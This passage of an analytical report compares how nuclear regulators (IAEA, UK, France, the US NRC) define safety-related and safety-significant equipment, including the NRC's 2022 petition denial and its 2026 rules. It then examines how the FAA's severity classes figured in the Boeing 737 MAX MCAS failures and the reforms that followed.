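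In October 2022, the French authority also objected to a draft legal text that referred to "functions important for nuclear safety", because French nuclear safety regulation did not use the expression (ASN, 2022). It proposed referring instead to functions that are necessary for the nuclear safety demonstration or that check on those functions, and adopting the 2012 order's definition of that demonstration. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had included a very similar phrase in US regulations in 1971 without criteria for applying it, and the NRC was still dealing with the consequences half a century later.

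### A backup diesel generator under the three systems

Suppose a reactor loses its connection to the electricity grid and shuts down. The fuel keeps producing heat, and a diesel generator powers the pumps that remove it. In the US, such a generator is normally safety-related.

Under the IAEA's method, removing this heat is a function that brings the plant to a controlled state, and it is in category 1 if its failure could cause a release above the limits for a design-basis accident. Under Requirement 27 of SSR-2/1, designers classify support systems according to what they support, so they initially put the diesel in class 1. The designer could argue for a lower class if other equipment would keep the reactor cool for several hours, long enough to repair the diesel. A second diesel, installed only in case all the ordinary backup power fails, would support a category 2 function and initially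 be in class 2. In the IAEA's vocabulary, the first diesel is a safety system support feature, so it isn't "safety related".

A British operator would probably reach similar results. Cooling the core is a category A function, and the diesel is a principal means of sustaining it, which suggests class 1. The second diesel makes a significant contribution to that function, which suggests class 2. An operator could defend a different scheme, but condition 28 would require it to maintain both machines however it classified them.

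In France, if the safety demonstration relies on both diesels, then the diesels, the software that starts them and the instruments that show whether they are running are all elements important for protection. Their periodic tests are activities important for protection. The definition has no grades, so the operator distinguishes between the two diesels through the requirements it sets for each. For example, it might require the first to start within 15 seconds and the second within an hour (these figures are invented).

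The three systems agree about the diesels because their role is obvious. The fans that cool the diesel's room are harder to classify. Under the IAEA's method, they initially share the diesel's class because they support it, although the designer may be able to lower their class if the room heats up slowly. A British inspector would have to decide whether the fans' contribution to safety is significant. In France, the fans' status depends on whether the safety demonstration needs them to work, and an operator that wrongly left them out would be breaking a specific rule. For the same omission in Britain, ONR would have to show that the operator's safety case or maintenance arrangements were inadequate.

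### Selling one reactor in several countries

These differences create work for companies that sell the same reactor in several countries. EDF and AREVA (2012) first issued the classification chapter of their British safety report for the EPR, a large French-designed reactor, in January 2008. They later rewrote the whole chapter, partly to use the British scheme of categories A to C and classes 1 to 3, and by November 2012 it was 74 pages long. The rewrite also took account of a proposed change to the control system and applied the classification method more consistently to buildings and other civil structures.

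Rewriting a chapter costs little compared with buying different equipment. Baroni and colleagues cite an NRC document saying that a safety-related three-inch stainless steel gate valve could cost 50 times as much as an ordinary one, and they estimate that clearer terms could save a project millions of dollars. Like the prices quoted for the relief valve at Surry, the 50-fold figure may overstate how much the label adds. It shows why a vendor would contest a class, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much differences between countries add to the cost of a whole reactor.

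Reactor vendors have tried to reduce the confusion through their trade body, the World Nuclear Association. Johnson and Burzynski's report for the association explains the concepts that companies must apply correctly to license control systems. A standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC (2021), applies the IAEA's method to control and electrical power systems. ONR considers its guide consistent with that standard's approach, so a vendor can use much the same reasoning in Britain as in other countries that follow the IAEA.

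US categories are harder to match to the IAEA's. Baroni and colleagues point out that neither the NRC nor the American electrical engineering standards have a name for equipment that is important to safety but not safety-related, although many items in the IAEA's lower classes would fall into this group. Licence applicants had told NRC staff that they struggled to determine which equipment belonged in it.

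## The NRC's refusal of 2022 and its new definitions of 2026

In July 2015 Kurt Schaefer, who had worked for General Electric and Westinghouse for over 40 years, petitioned the NRC to define "important to safety" in § 50.2, alongside "safety-related". Anyone can petition the agency to change a regulation. Schaefer wrote that the industry was on its third generation of engineers and regulators without a clear definition, and that there was "no excuse for not having a concise set of functional criteria". The NRC refused in March 2022. Four years later it published licensing rules that define a class of equipment much like the one he had in mind.

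### Ten criteria and twelve submissions

Schaefer's definition listed ten kinds of equipment and function, lettered (a) to (j). Comments reprinted in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Responses to Public Comments* describe several of them. Item (a) was everything safety-related. Item (b) covered whatever the plant's safety analysis assumed or used to cope with expected faults and other events short of an accident. Item (c) covered equipment for a total loss of alternating-current power, a failure to shut down and similar events. Items (i) and (j) covered equipment for severe accidents and for disasters like Fukushima, as each plant's licensing documents described it.

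Schaefer said that items (a) to (h) came directly from existing regulations and that the other two reflected guidance and requests that plants had already committed to follow. His list would mostly have brought equipment that the NRC already regulated under separate rules into one definition.

He also quoted two definitions from the NRC staff's abandoned draft of 1986. The first covered equipment for which the staff had required some specialised treatment, either in a plant's licensing documents or in general rules. The second covered equipment that the licensing documents described and that provided reasonable assurance against undue risk to the public. Schaefer thought both were too general to count as definitions. The first would have protected utilities from open-ended duties, but it covered only what the NRC had already regulated, so nobody could have used it to find equipment that the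 NRC had missed.

The NRC invited comments in January 2016 and received 12 submissions containing 102 comments. It counted seven submissions against the petition, three in favour and two from Schaefer. It described the supporters as public interest groups, although its table lists all three (Paul Sicard, Samuel Miranda and Gary Johnson) as private citizens.

Some of the seven opponents still wanted the term defined. Joe Weiss of Applied Control Solutions wanted to broaden it to cover any system that could affect safety systems through an electronic connection. Margaret Harding of 4 Factor Consulting and a working group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) wanted a clear definition in a technical standard. GE Hitachi, a reactor vendor, doubted that the missing definition had caused problems, but suggested that the NRC consider several safety classes like those in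 other countries. It called Schaefer's list, without item (a), a reasonable definition of a middle safety class.

The other three were the Nuclear Energy Institute, a utility group concerned with equipment qualification, and the operator Exelon. The utility group and Exelon both endorsed the Institute's comments. The NRC could fairly count all seven as unwilling to support Schaefer's binding definition, but the total is little evidence of how many people were content with no definition at all.

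### Testing the reasons for refusal

The NRC gave four main reasons for denying the petition. It said that operators and its own staff already understood the term, and that each plant's licensing documents recorded how it applied there. It also said that a definition could have unintended effects on existing licences and would bring no safety benefit.

The best evidence of a settled understanding came from § 50.49, the rule on electrical equipment in accident conditions. The Nuclear Energy Institute said that operators had used that rule's own definition for over 30 years with few questions. This shows that a definition written for one rule can work well, but not that the general term has a settled meaning. The Institute claimed only that people had reached common understandings "for each context".

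Other commenters reported confusion. Schaefer said that General Electric, in a safety standard, told staff not to use the term "important to safety" because it was undefined. Johnson wrote that, in his experience, the lack of a definition led people to apply NRC requirements inconsistently, and that some critical systems might not be independently checked as a result. The NRC replied that it knew of no safety issue this had caused, and it repeatedly pointed out that operators had not complained.

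Operators aren't the best source on this point, because a company that largely decides which of its equipment belongs in a class has little reason to ask for a stricter test. Utilities complained about the undefined term in the 1980s, but by 2016 their trade association was defending the absence of a definition, most likely because specific rules had settled most of the disputes by then.

The argument from plant-specific documents is better, at least for existing plants. An inspector can look up how an operator classified a pump in the final safety analysis report, the main description of the plant in its licensing file. In the NRC's example from fire protection, almost all the plants that adopted an optional risk-based fire rule had modified their equipment, which lowered their estimated frequency of core damage. New equipment that was not safety-related still counted as important to safety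 because the plant needed it to shut down after a fire.

These documents help much less with equipment that serves several plants. Schaefer pointed out that the operators of two functionally identical plants might interpret the term differently, and that a definition in one plant's documents might not match the regulations. A supplier to both plants would then have to satisfy both interpretations. A plant that hasn't been designed yet has no licensing documents to consult.

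When the NRC asked for examples in which the lack of formal definitions had "directly resulted in adverse consequences to external stakeholders", the IEEE group described a problem for suppliers. Some operators demand "augmented quality" for equipment that is not safety-related, but that phrase is not clearly defined either, so one operator might require tougher earthquake or radiation tests than another. The NRC agreed that this could happen and defended it as flexibility. The group also said that the unclear terms made it harder to align American standards with international ones, which left products developed for the US market in a difficult position abroad. The NRC accepted that harmonisation would be useful but said it could not justify a new rule without a safety benefit.

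Yet when the Nuclear Energy Institute wrote that it knew of no examples of harm, the NRC agreed that outside parties had "experienced no adverse consequences". That is hard to reconcile with its answers to the IEEE group. The NRC could reasonably have called the group's examples weak, because they named no plant and no sum of money, but it treated them as if they did not exist. It had also asked about harm to stakeholders in general, then discounted reported costs because they were not safety problems.

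Weiss had analysed three events in which systems that nobody would have classed as important to safety caused trouble through their electronic connections. One event shut down a nuclear plant automatically, another cut a plant's outside power supply, and in the third operators could no longer monitor or control a turbine. The NRC answered that its maintenance rule already addressed such events and that its cybersecurity guide already covered such systems, including any device that gives an attacker a path to a critical system. This answers Weiss well because it identifies text that applies to the equipment. It also suggests that a well-written specific rule can serve much of the purpose of a general definition.

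The Nuclear Energy Institute estimated that the unintended effects of a new definition would cost tens of millions of dollars per site, because operators would have to review electrical equipment again, rewrite procedures, and perhaps buy and test new items. It supported the figure with a list of tasks but no calculation. Schaefer replied that existing operators would face none of this work or cost, because he wanted the definition to apply only to new plants and new regulations, and to be voluntary for everyone else. The NRC did not believe that any wording could avoid implications for existing licences.

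It had a point about the text. Schaefer himself said that hundreds of statements in regulations and regulatory documents used the term. If his definition had applied only to new plants, the term would have had different meanings at old and new plants, even within the same regulation. GE Hitachi added that the NRC would have to check rules that regulate such equipment without using the term.

Whether a definition would improve safety is harder to settle. The NRC accepted that some equipment outside the safety-related class matters a great deal. Johnson had studied accidents that badly damaged reactor cores and found that many of the control systems and operator displays involved in causing them were not safety systems. This shows that equipment outside the class can be dangerous, but not that a definition would have prevented the accidents. Nobody named an item that a plant had neglected because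 the term was undefined, but this is only weak reassurance because such neglect is hard to see before an accident.

For existing plants, the NRC's refusal was defensible on cost because the agency had written so many specific rules since the 1970s. It didn't need its much weaker argument that everyone already understood the term.

### A named middle class in Part 53

Johnson had also asked the NRC to give a name to the category of equipment that is important to safety but not safety-related. He wrote that "the lack of a name for this important category makes it easy to ignore." The agency declined, but in its final rule for Part 53, published in March 2026, it used the name "non-safety-related but safety-significant".

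The NRC wrote Part 53 in response to the 2019 Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act. Part 53 keeps the term "safety-related" but drops the three purposes that define it in the older rules. Equipment qualifies instead if the plant relies on it to meet the safety criteria in § 53.210 for design-basis accidents. The key criterion is a radiation dose of 25 rem over two hours.

Equipment in the new middle class is not safety-related but is "relied on to achieve adequate defense in depth or perform risk-significant functions", and must also "warrant special treatment". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, repeats this definition to extend the term to the older rules.

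According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Response to Public Comments* (2026), an applicant starts with safety criteria for the whole plant and works out which safety functions the plant must perform to meet them. It then chooses design features, human actions and "programmatic controls", such as procedures, to perform those functions. Finally, it sets a measurable standard, called a functional design criterion, for each design feature.

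In an invented example, air can cool a reactor after shutdown. The dose limit is the safety criterion, and removing leftover heat is one of the functions needed to meet it. A duct that draws in outside air performs that function, and its functional design criterion might be to remove two megawatts on the hottest expected day. If the analysis of design-basis accidents relies on the duct, the duct is safety-related. An electric pump that can also cool the reactor is not safety-related if that analysis does not rely on it. But the pump belongs in the middle class if it warrants special treatment, either because the plant needs it as a second layer of defence or because the risk assessment shows that losing it would matter. A periodic check for birds' nests in the duct is a programmatic control.

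This method doesn't assume that every reactor has the same parts. A design that runs at low pressure may not need a coolant pressure boundary to protect the public, so an applicant doesn't have to classify one just because water-cooled reactors have one. The method also addresses the main complaint about "important to safety", because the applicant has to trace the goal for the whole plant down to individual items.

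The definition still leaves room for argument. The requirement that an item "warrant special treatment" is partly circular, since the purpose of the class is to identify items for special treatment. Michael Keller of Hybrid Power Technologies objected that a dose limit without a frequency cannot establish risk. The NRC replied that applicants analyse design-basis accidents with fixed assumptions, not frequencies. Applicants also choose many of the criteria used to assess their plants. For events other than design-basis accidents, § 53.450(e) requires them to define their own criteria for judging whether the plant's response is adequate. The NRC reviews those criteria, but two applicants could propose different ones.

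Keller also said that the new definition of "safety-related" mixed up the old class with "important to safety", had almost no precedent and was probably illegal. He proposed a version of the traditional purposes with a frequency limit of 10⁻⁵. The NRC answered that applicants who preferred more prescriptive rules could use Parts 50 and 52. The meaning of "safety-related" now depends on the country a plant is in and, in the United States, on the licensing route it used.

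### Which terms the NRC defined

The NRC received 915 comments on Part 53 in 152 submissions. Several concerned Part 53's definitions, and the Nuclear Energy Institute made many of the requests below.

| Term | What the commenter wanted | What the NRC did |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic risk assessment | A definition that matched the one on the NRC's website | Deleted the definition |
| Consensus code or standard | No definition, since the draft left out parts of the national process for writing standards | Deleted the definition |
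| Defence in depth | No definition, or one that called it a "design philosophy" | Kept its definition |
| Special treatment | A clear distinction between the requirements for the two classes | Distinguished the classes but refused to prescribe the treatments |
| Licensing-basis events | The familiar terms from older rules and guidance | Kept its new terms |
| Adequate protection | A clearer definition of the legal standard for a licence | Left it undefined |

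The NRC lost little by deleting the two definitions. Standards bodies already define "consensus standard" in their own ways, and a federal definition could have conflicted with theirs. The NRC already had a definition of "probabilistic risk assessment" on its website, and it decided that the rule didn't need one.

Defence in depth was different because Part 53 makes it a requirement in its own right. In Part 50, the NRC implements the idea through detailed design rules, so nobody has to apply the phrase directly. Part 53 has fewer such rules, so an applicant that must provide defence in depth needs to know what will count. Calling it a "design philosophy" would not have made that clear.

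A definition of special treatment would have fixed how much care each item gets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted applicants to choose treatments suited to their own designs, and it said that a more prescriptive definition could reduce that flexibility. It kept some fixed requirements for safety-related equipment, such as quality assurance. Part 53 therefore sets firmer rules for which equipment belongs in the middle class than for what an operator must do with it.

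In the argument over event terms, the NRC reasoned very differently than it had in 2022, when it treated each plant's own approach to "important to safety" as a reason not to define the term. The Nuclear Energy Institute warned that new event terms would cause misunderstanding, much as opponents of Schaefer's petition had warned about a new definition. This time the NRC said it did not want to make Part 53 vaguer by leaving out definitions and "encouraging each applicant to develop unique approaches and terminology".

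### The July 2026 proposal

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The rewrite the agency proposed in July 2026 covers subjects from emergency planning to fuel enrichment. The NRC estimated that the rewrite would save the agency and industry a total of $1.86 billion, or $802 million with future savings discounted at 7 percent a year. Three of the changes affect how the older rules, Parts 50 and 52, classify equipment.

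One proposed change would fill a gap in the definition of "safety-related", which depends on design-basis events. Section 50.2 has never defined those events or specified how to choose them. Applicants have relied on a chapter of the NRC staff's review manual that suits large water-cooled reactors. The NRC now says this has made it unclear which equipment in newer designs needs special treatment. It proposes to define "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" in the regulation and to put the thresholds between them in a guide.

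The guide would sort events mainly by how often the initial fault happens, not how often the whole accident happens. If a fault happens once in 100 years but causes an accident only when two pumps also fail, the full sequence might happen once in a million years. The fault would still count as a once-in-100-years event. The NRC chose this approach because calculating the frequency of whole accidents usually takes a full risk assessment, and it did not want to add that requirement to Part 50. An applicant could justify another approach without an exemption. But moving the threshold in the guide could change which equipment is safety-related, even if the three criteria in the regulation stayed the same.

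Another proposed change would make when a company may start building depend on how equipment is classified. The NRC must authorise "construction" before it begins. Since 2007, the definition of construction has used the maintenance rule's list of equipment, with additions for security and emergency planning. The proposed definition would cover building work only if it involves equipment with a safety-related or safety-significant function and could affect that function. A company could do other building work without an NRC licence, and without a federal environmental review if no other federal approval was involved.

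The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reasons that if none of its quality requirements apply to how a company designs and builds an item, it has nothing specifically nuclear to approve. It could still set requirements for operating the item later. This seems sensible for an ordinary turbine hall. Borderline cases are riskier, because the applicant would classify the items itself, and the NRC only encourages it to discuss the results beforehand. If reviewers later decide that a foundation supports a safety function, the applicant will already have built it, and operating requirements are a poor way to check whether the concrete was mixed properly.

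The undefined term "important to safety" would also matter more than before. Applicants under Part 50 or 52 would have to confirm that General Design Criterion 1 did not require quality assurance for the items they left out. They would therefore need to decide what the term means to know whether they could start pouring concrete.

The third change is a new Appendix T, an optional alternative to the quality assurance rules in Appendix B. The NRC says Appendix B has had no substantial update since 1970. It also reports complaints that Appendix B doesn't explicitly address software and that many suppliers outside the nuclear industry don't know how to follow it. Appendix T draws on ISO 19443, an international quality standard for nuclear suppliers, and has 11 general criteria instead of Appendix B's 18, with separate requirements for software. It would cover both safety-related and "non-safety-related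 but safety-significant" equipment, with requirements applied in proportion to the importance of each item's function.

To use this option, an applicant would have to identify an earlier plant of the same design that had already been built and operated. The new plant could not differ from it in ways that changed how equipment was classified, designed, made or run. In return, the NRC might no longer need to oversee the applicant's suppliers. Experience with the first plant is good evidence about the design and about factories that inspectors have already visited, but weaker evidence about a factory that later changes its staff or its source of steel. Much would therefore depend on how well the applicant checked its own suppliers.

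The NRC planned to take comments for 45 days after publication, so the wording of all three changes could differ in the final rule.

### Whether new plants explain the change

The NRC could define a middle class in Part 53 without disturbing any existing licence. Because it was writing the whole part at once, it also did not have to check hundreds of old passages for conflicts. In 2022, the agency had twice told commenters that it might address safety classification for new plants in Part 53. GE Hitachi had similarly said in 2016 that defining more terms might be useful in a new regulatory regime but could do more harm than good in the old one.

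New plants are only part of the explanation, though. Schaefer had asked for a definition that would bind only new plants, and the NRC refused partly because of how it would affect old ones. Companies can also still license new plants under Parts 50 and 52. Part 53 is open to all commercial reactors, including conventional water-cooled ones, so a company could license the same design under either Part 53 or the older rules, but only Part 53 defines the middle class of components.

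The July proposal also weakens the argument that a new definition must affect existing operators. The proposed definition of "design basis event" would apply to applications received at least 180 days after the rule takes effect, and existing operators could choose whether to adopt it. Schaefer had suggested essentially this arrangement. The arrangement would be harder to apply to "important to safety" because that term appears in so many rules, but the NRC had said it did not believe any wording could work.

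Outside pressure probably explains much of the difference between the 2022 refusal and the 2026 definitions. Schaefer petitioned alone, and the agency took more than six years to answer him. Part 53 had the backing of an act of Congress, and the NRC says that the executive order "catalyzed" work on the July proposal, including some changes that had not previously been priorities. Under that proposal, a company that licensed the first plant of a new design under Part 50 would still have to determine for itself which equipment was important to safety.

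## Aircraft certification: the Boeing 737 MAX and the move from advisory to binding definitions

The NRC's July 2026 proposal would define a design-basis event in regulation and leave the thresholds to a guide. US aviation law has had a similar split since 2024, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) moved its severity classes from guidance into regulation but left the numerical thresholds in guidance. The FAA, which certifies airliner designs, classifies failure conditions instead of parts. A failure condition is the effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people in it. The same sensor can therefore matter much more on one aircraft than on another, depending on which systems use its signal.

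### Severity classes and allowed probabilities

The main rule, 14 CFR 25.1309, covers the systems of large airliners. A manufacturer lists the ways each function could fail, including operating when it shouldn't, and judges how severe each failure's effect would be. It must then show that each failure is rare enough for its severity. The table gives the usual limits and applies them to a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

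| Class | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour | Most the invented fleet could expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | No calculation required | No set limit |
| Major | Reduced control or redundancy, or a much busier crew | 10⁻⁵ ("remote") | 30 a year |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or death or serious injury of a few people | 10⁻⁷ ("extremely remote") | One in about 3 years |
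| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ ("extremely improbable") | One in about 330 years |

The limits apply to each failure condition separately. If a manufacturer mistakes a catastrophic condition for a major one, the allowed frequency is 10,000 times too high.

Until 2024, § 25.1309 contained only two levels and none of these numbers. A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing had to be "extremely improbable". One that would reduce the capability of the aircraft, or the crew's ability to cope, had to be "improbable". The class names and the figures were in guidance, mainly the FAA's Advisory Circular 25.1309-1A of 1988. Even the circular had no separate "hazardous" class, which manufacturers took from European guidance and later American drafts. They didn't have to follow the circular's process, but according to the NTSB's *Assumptions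 Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a manufacturer that skipped it had to demonstrate compliance in another way, such as by flight tests. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates US transport accidents.)

The circular's position on single failures mattered as much as its numbers. The preamble to the FAA's new rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), quotes the circular's position that the agency could not generally accept that a failure condition caused by a single failure was extremely improbable. A designer therefore had to make sure that no single fault could cause a catastrophe, however reliable the part. A "major" condition could depend on a single part if that part failed rarely enough.

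### How Boeing classified MCAS

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, and a high reading from either one was enough to trigger MCAS.

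Boeing assessed the hazard of MCAS activating when it shouldn't and moving the stabiliser as far as the software allowed, and classed it as "major" for the normal range of flight conditions. According to the NTSB, Boeing reasoned that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning, the flight path changing or the control column getting heavier. They could then hold the aircraft level with the column or the electric trim switches. If the stabiliser kept moving, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the standard procedure, which includes switching off the trim motor.

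Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team that included members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators. FAA guidance allowed one second to recognise a malfunction and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, or a little over one degree in four seconds. Boeing expected a pilot to overcome that without trouble.

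The FAA had written that guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the figures, but found a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer to respond to abnormal events, even when they expected them.

Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a fault that could have caused the movement. The NTSB found that this left out the other effects of a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. On a real flight, the fault would also make the control column shake to warn of a stall and trigger alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed.

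Boeing did use the stricter "hazardous" class for a part of the flight envelope that the aircraft rarely enters, but its calculation shows how much room the guidance left. The limit for a hazardous condition was 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Because Boeing assumed a probability of 10⁻³ that the aircraft would be in that part of the envelope, the system itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷). That rate is ten times the limit for a "major" condition, which still applied to the same failure in normal flight. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered the calculation non-standard because, in its view, the 10⁻³ figure was meant for choosing flight tests.

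### A function that changed after the assessment

Boeing first designed the 737 MAX version of MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to those conditions. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so the software had to move it further. Christopher Hart, who chaired the joint review, wrote that MCAS had evolved from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

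Boeing's pilots tested the change in a motion simulator and concluded that the hazard class was still right. However, the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of any version of the software after the high-speed one. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need to update the assessment. It had also concluded that several unwanted activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would restore the aircraft's trim after each one.

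A separate Boeing analysis covered faulty angle-of-attack sensors, but only in the worst case, with one sensor lost and the other giving wrong readings. Boeing already considered that case catastrophic, so it did not revisit the analysis when it added MCAS. It therefore never properly examined the simpler case of one sensor giving wrong readings, which on the MAX could move the stabiliser as well as set off alerts. The certification process for modified aircraft made this case easier to miss, since it concentrated on what had changed and what the changes affected. The sensors fell into neither group, even though their readings affected MCAS.

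FAA engineers were badly placed to notice this because the description of MCAS was spread over several documents. The agency also kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents only at first, and later delegated it to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 people in the organisation that did this delegated work, while the FAA office overseeing them had 45.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to present MCAS as something familiar. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, quotes the summary of a 2013 Boeing meeting. Employees worried that if they emphasised MCAS as new, "there may be greater certification and training impact", and they planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system. Republicans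 on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

Boeing replied that its employees had repeatedly mentioned MCAS to regulators by name and described it as new. That may well be true, but regulators also needed to know how the system worked. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA staff could not have learned from Boeing's certification documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

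### The two crashes and the single sensor

On October 29, 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. MCAS stopped briefly while the flaps were extended, then resumed, and this cycle repeated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few inputs, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, a similar fault on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 led to a crash that killed 157.

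The first MCAS inputs on these flights lasted nine or ten seconds. At 0.27 degrees a second, an input of that length moves the stabiliser about two and a half degrees, more than twice as far as it would move in the four seconds Boeing assumed.

The response Boeing expected was possible. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault, switched off the trim motor and landed safely. But they noticed the pattern only after several activations, and the problem returned when the captain turned the motor back on once. The Ethiopian crew also appear to have switched the motor off, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim when they did, and the flight data suggest that they later switched it on again. The NTSB noted that the three crews responded differently and that none of their responses matched Boeing's assumptions.

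Because the systems that supported MCAS had to meet only the requirements for a "major" hazard, Boeing was able to have the software act on one sensor without comparing it with the other. If Boeing had classed unwanted activation as catastrophic, the circular's principle on single failures would have ruled this design out. In its review of the aircraft before it returned to service, the FAA (2022) listed reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue, followed by MCAS's repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser.

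Boeing also had to explain how its hazard assessments of the whole aircraft related to those of individual systems. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), a meeting in September 2019 led to a document that did this. The board accepted the analysis, although Boeing wrote the document more than two years after the FAA certified the aircraft.

### A sound definition with a bad prediction

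The definition of "major" was reasonable. An unwanted MCAS activation fits it if a pilot corrects the activation within four seconds, because the crew briefly has more work and less control. The same activation is catastrophic if the pilots are dealing with several alarms and don't correct it. Boeing's classification therefore depended on a mistaken prediction that pilots would correct the activation in time.

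FAA guidance was partly to blame. Boeing used the same assumptions about how pilots would respond on all its models, and the NTSB found them consistent with the agency's regulations and guidance. Indonesia's investigators reached a similar conclusion in their final report on the Lion Air crash, listing mistaken assumptions about the crew's response among the contributing factors.

Boeing also made errors. Section 25.1309 already required manufacturers to consider the warnings a crew would receive, but Boeing's simulator tests omitted most of them. Boeing also relied on pilot action as the main protection before trying to remove the hazard by design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this contradicted Boeing's own instructions for safe design.

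The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argued that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the regulatory system "fundamentally flawed". Members of the joint review were less sure that the aircraft had complied, and asked the FAA to re-examine compliance with rules on stalls, the autopilot and the flight manual. The committee's argument is stronger on the timing of pilot responses, where Boeing could follow the guidance and still reach a dangerous conclusion.

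Putting the same definition of "major" into binding law would probably not have changed Boeing's classification. The NTSB instead made seven recommendations about predicting how pilots will respond to failures. For example, it wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and the FAA to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots.

### The 2020 act and safety-critical information

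Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires anyone who applies for or holds a type certificate for a large airliner to give the FAA "safety critical information", even where the FAA has delegated the certification work. (A type certificate is the FAA's approval of a design.) The information includes:

- the design, intended functions and failure modes of any system that operates a safety-critical flight control function, or otherwise changes the aircraft's path or speed, without a command from the crew
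- similar details of autopilots and automatic throttles
- any failure or operating condition that the company expects to have a hazardous or catastrophic outcome
- any handling characteristic that would break the rules without software to correct it
- safety assessments of these automatic systems, and of anything else whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic

The third item depends on the company's own judgement of severity, so Boeing would not have had to disclose a failure under it if it had classed that failure only as "major". Under the first item, Boeing would have had to describe MCAS whatever class it chose, because MCAS moved a flight control surface without a command from the pilots. The fourth item probably covers MCAS too, because the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the aircraft risked failing the handling rules without it. Unlike OSHA's idea for chemical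 plants, the act therefore doesn't depend only on what the company identifies as critical.

The act also requires a company to tell the FAA about any new information or design change that would materially alter what it has submitted. The FAA must check at several milestones whether a system has become novel or unusual. A company that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Congress also ordered the FAA to write rules requiring manufacturers to assess significant design changes using realistic pilot response times, and to update those assessments when the design changes again.

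These duties apply to the two main failures in the MCAS case, the outdated assessment and the scattered description, but they don't guarantee a correct classification. An FAA engineer who receives a full account of a system still has to notice that the pilots might be too busy to respond.

### What the FAA moved into regulation in 2024

On August 27, 2024, the FAA published its rule on system safety assessments, which took effect a month later. A new section, § 25.4, defines major, hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions, the matching probability terms and a "significant latent failure". The revised § 25.1309 ties each severity class to its probability term and bars single failures from causing catastrophic conditions. The rule defines the probability terms in words, so an "extremely improbable" condition is one not expected to occur during the total operating life of all aircraft of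 a type. The corresponding figure of 10⁻⁹ is still in an advisory circular.

The rule was not mainly a response to the 737 MAX. The accident recommendations that the FAA says the rule addresses date from 1999 to 2014, so they include none of the NTSB's seven recommendations from 2019. An advisory group had proposed changes to § 25.1309 by 2001, and the European regulator adopted them in 2003. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had already criticized the FAA's delay, saying it let manufacturers keep using "geriatric guidance".

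The FAA gave two main reasons for the new rule. First, regulations set different tests for different systems, and manufacturers were unsure which test to apply when one computer controlled several systems. Second, the old rules allowed designs in which a latent failure, one that nobody detects when it happens, could combine with a second failure to cause a disaster. For example, a backup pump could seize unnoticed a year before the main pump fails. The new rule limits the risk from such combinations and requires the inspections needed to find latent failures.

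Bombardier and Garmin wanted the definitions kept in guidance, where the FAA could change them more easily. Gulfstream thought several of the terms appeared too rarely in the regulations to need defining there. Boeing and two trade associations wanted more definitions, including one for "continued safe flight and landing". Boeing, Gulfstream and the two associations also suggested defining common words such as "critical" and "essential". The FAA refused both requests. It said § 25.4 was for key terms that were used in the new rules and new to the regulations, and it left further explanation to the circulars.

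The bigger complaint was about differences from European rules. Almost every organisation that commented wanted the FAA to match them more closely, because an aircraft sold in both the US and Europe might otherwise have to satisfy two sets of requirements. The FAA largely agreed. This helps explain why it rejected a Canadian proposal to treat any failure that kills someone as catastrophic, since the European definition of "hazardous" allows for a few deaths. European authorities keep their matching definitions in guidance, so the same words now have different legal force in the US and Europe.

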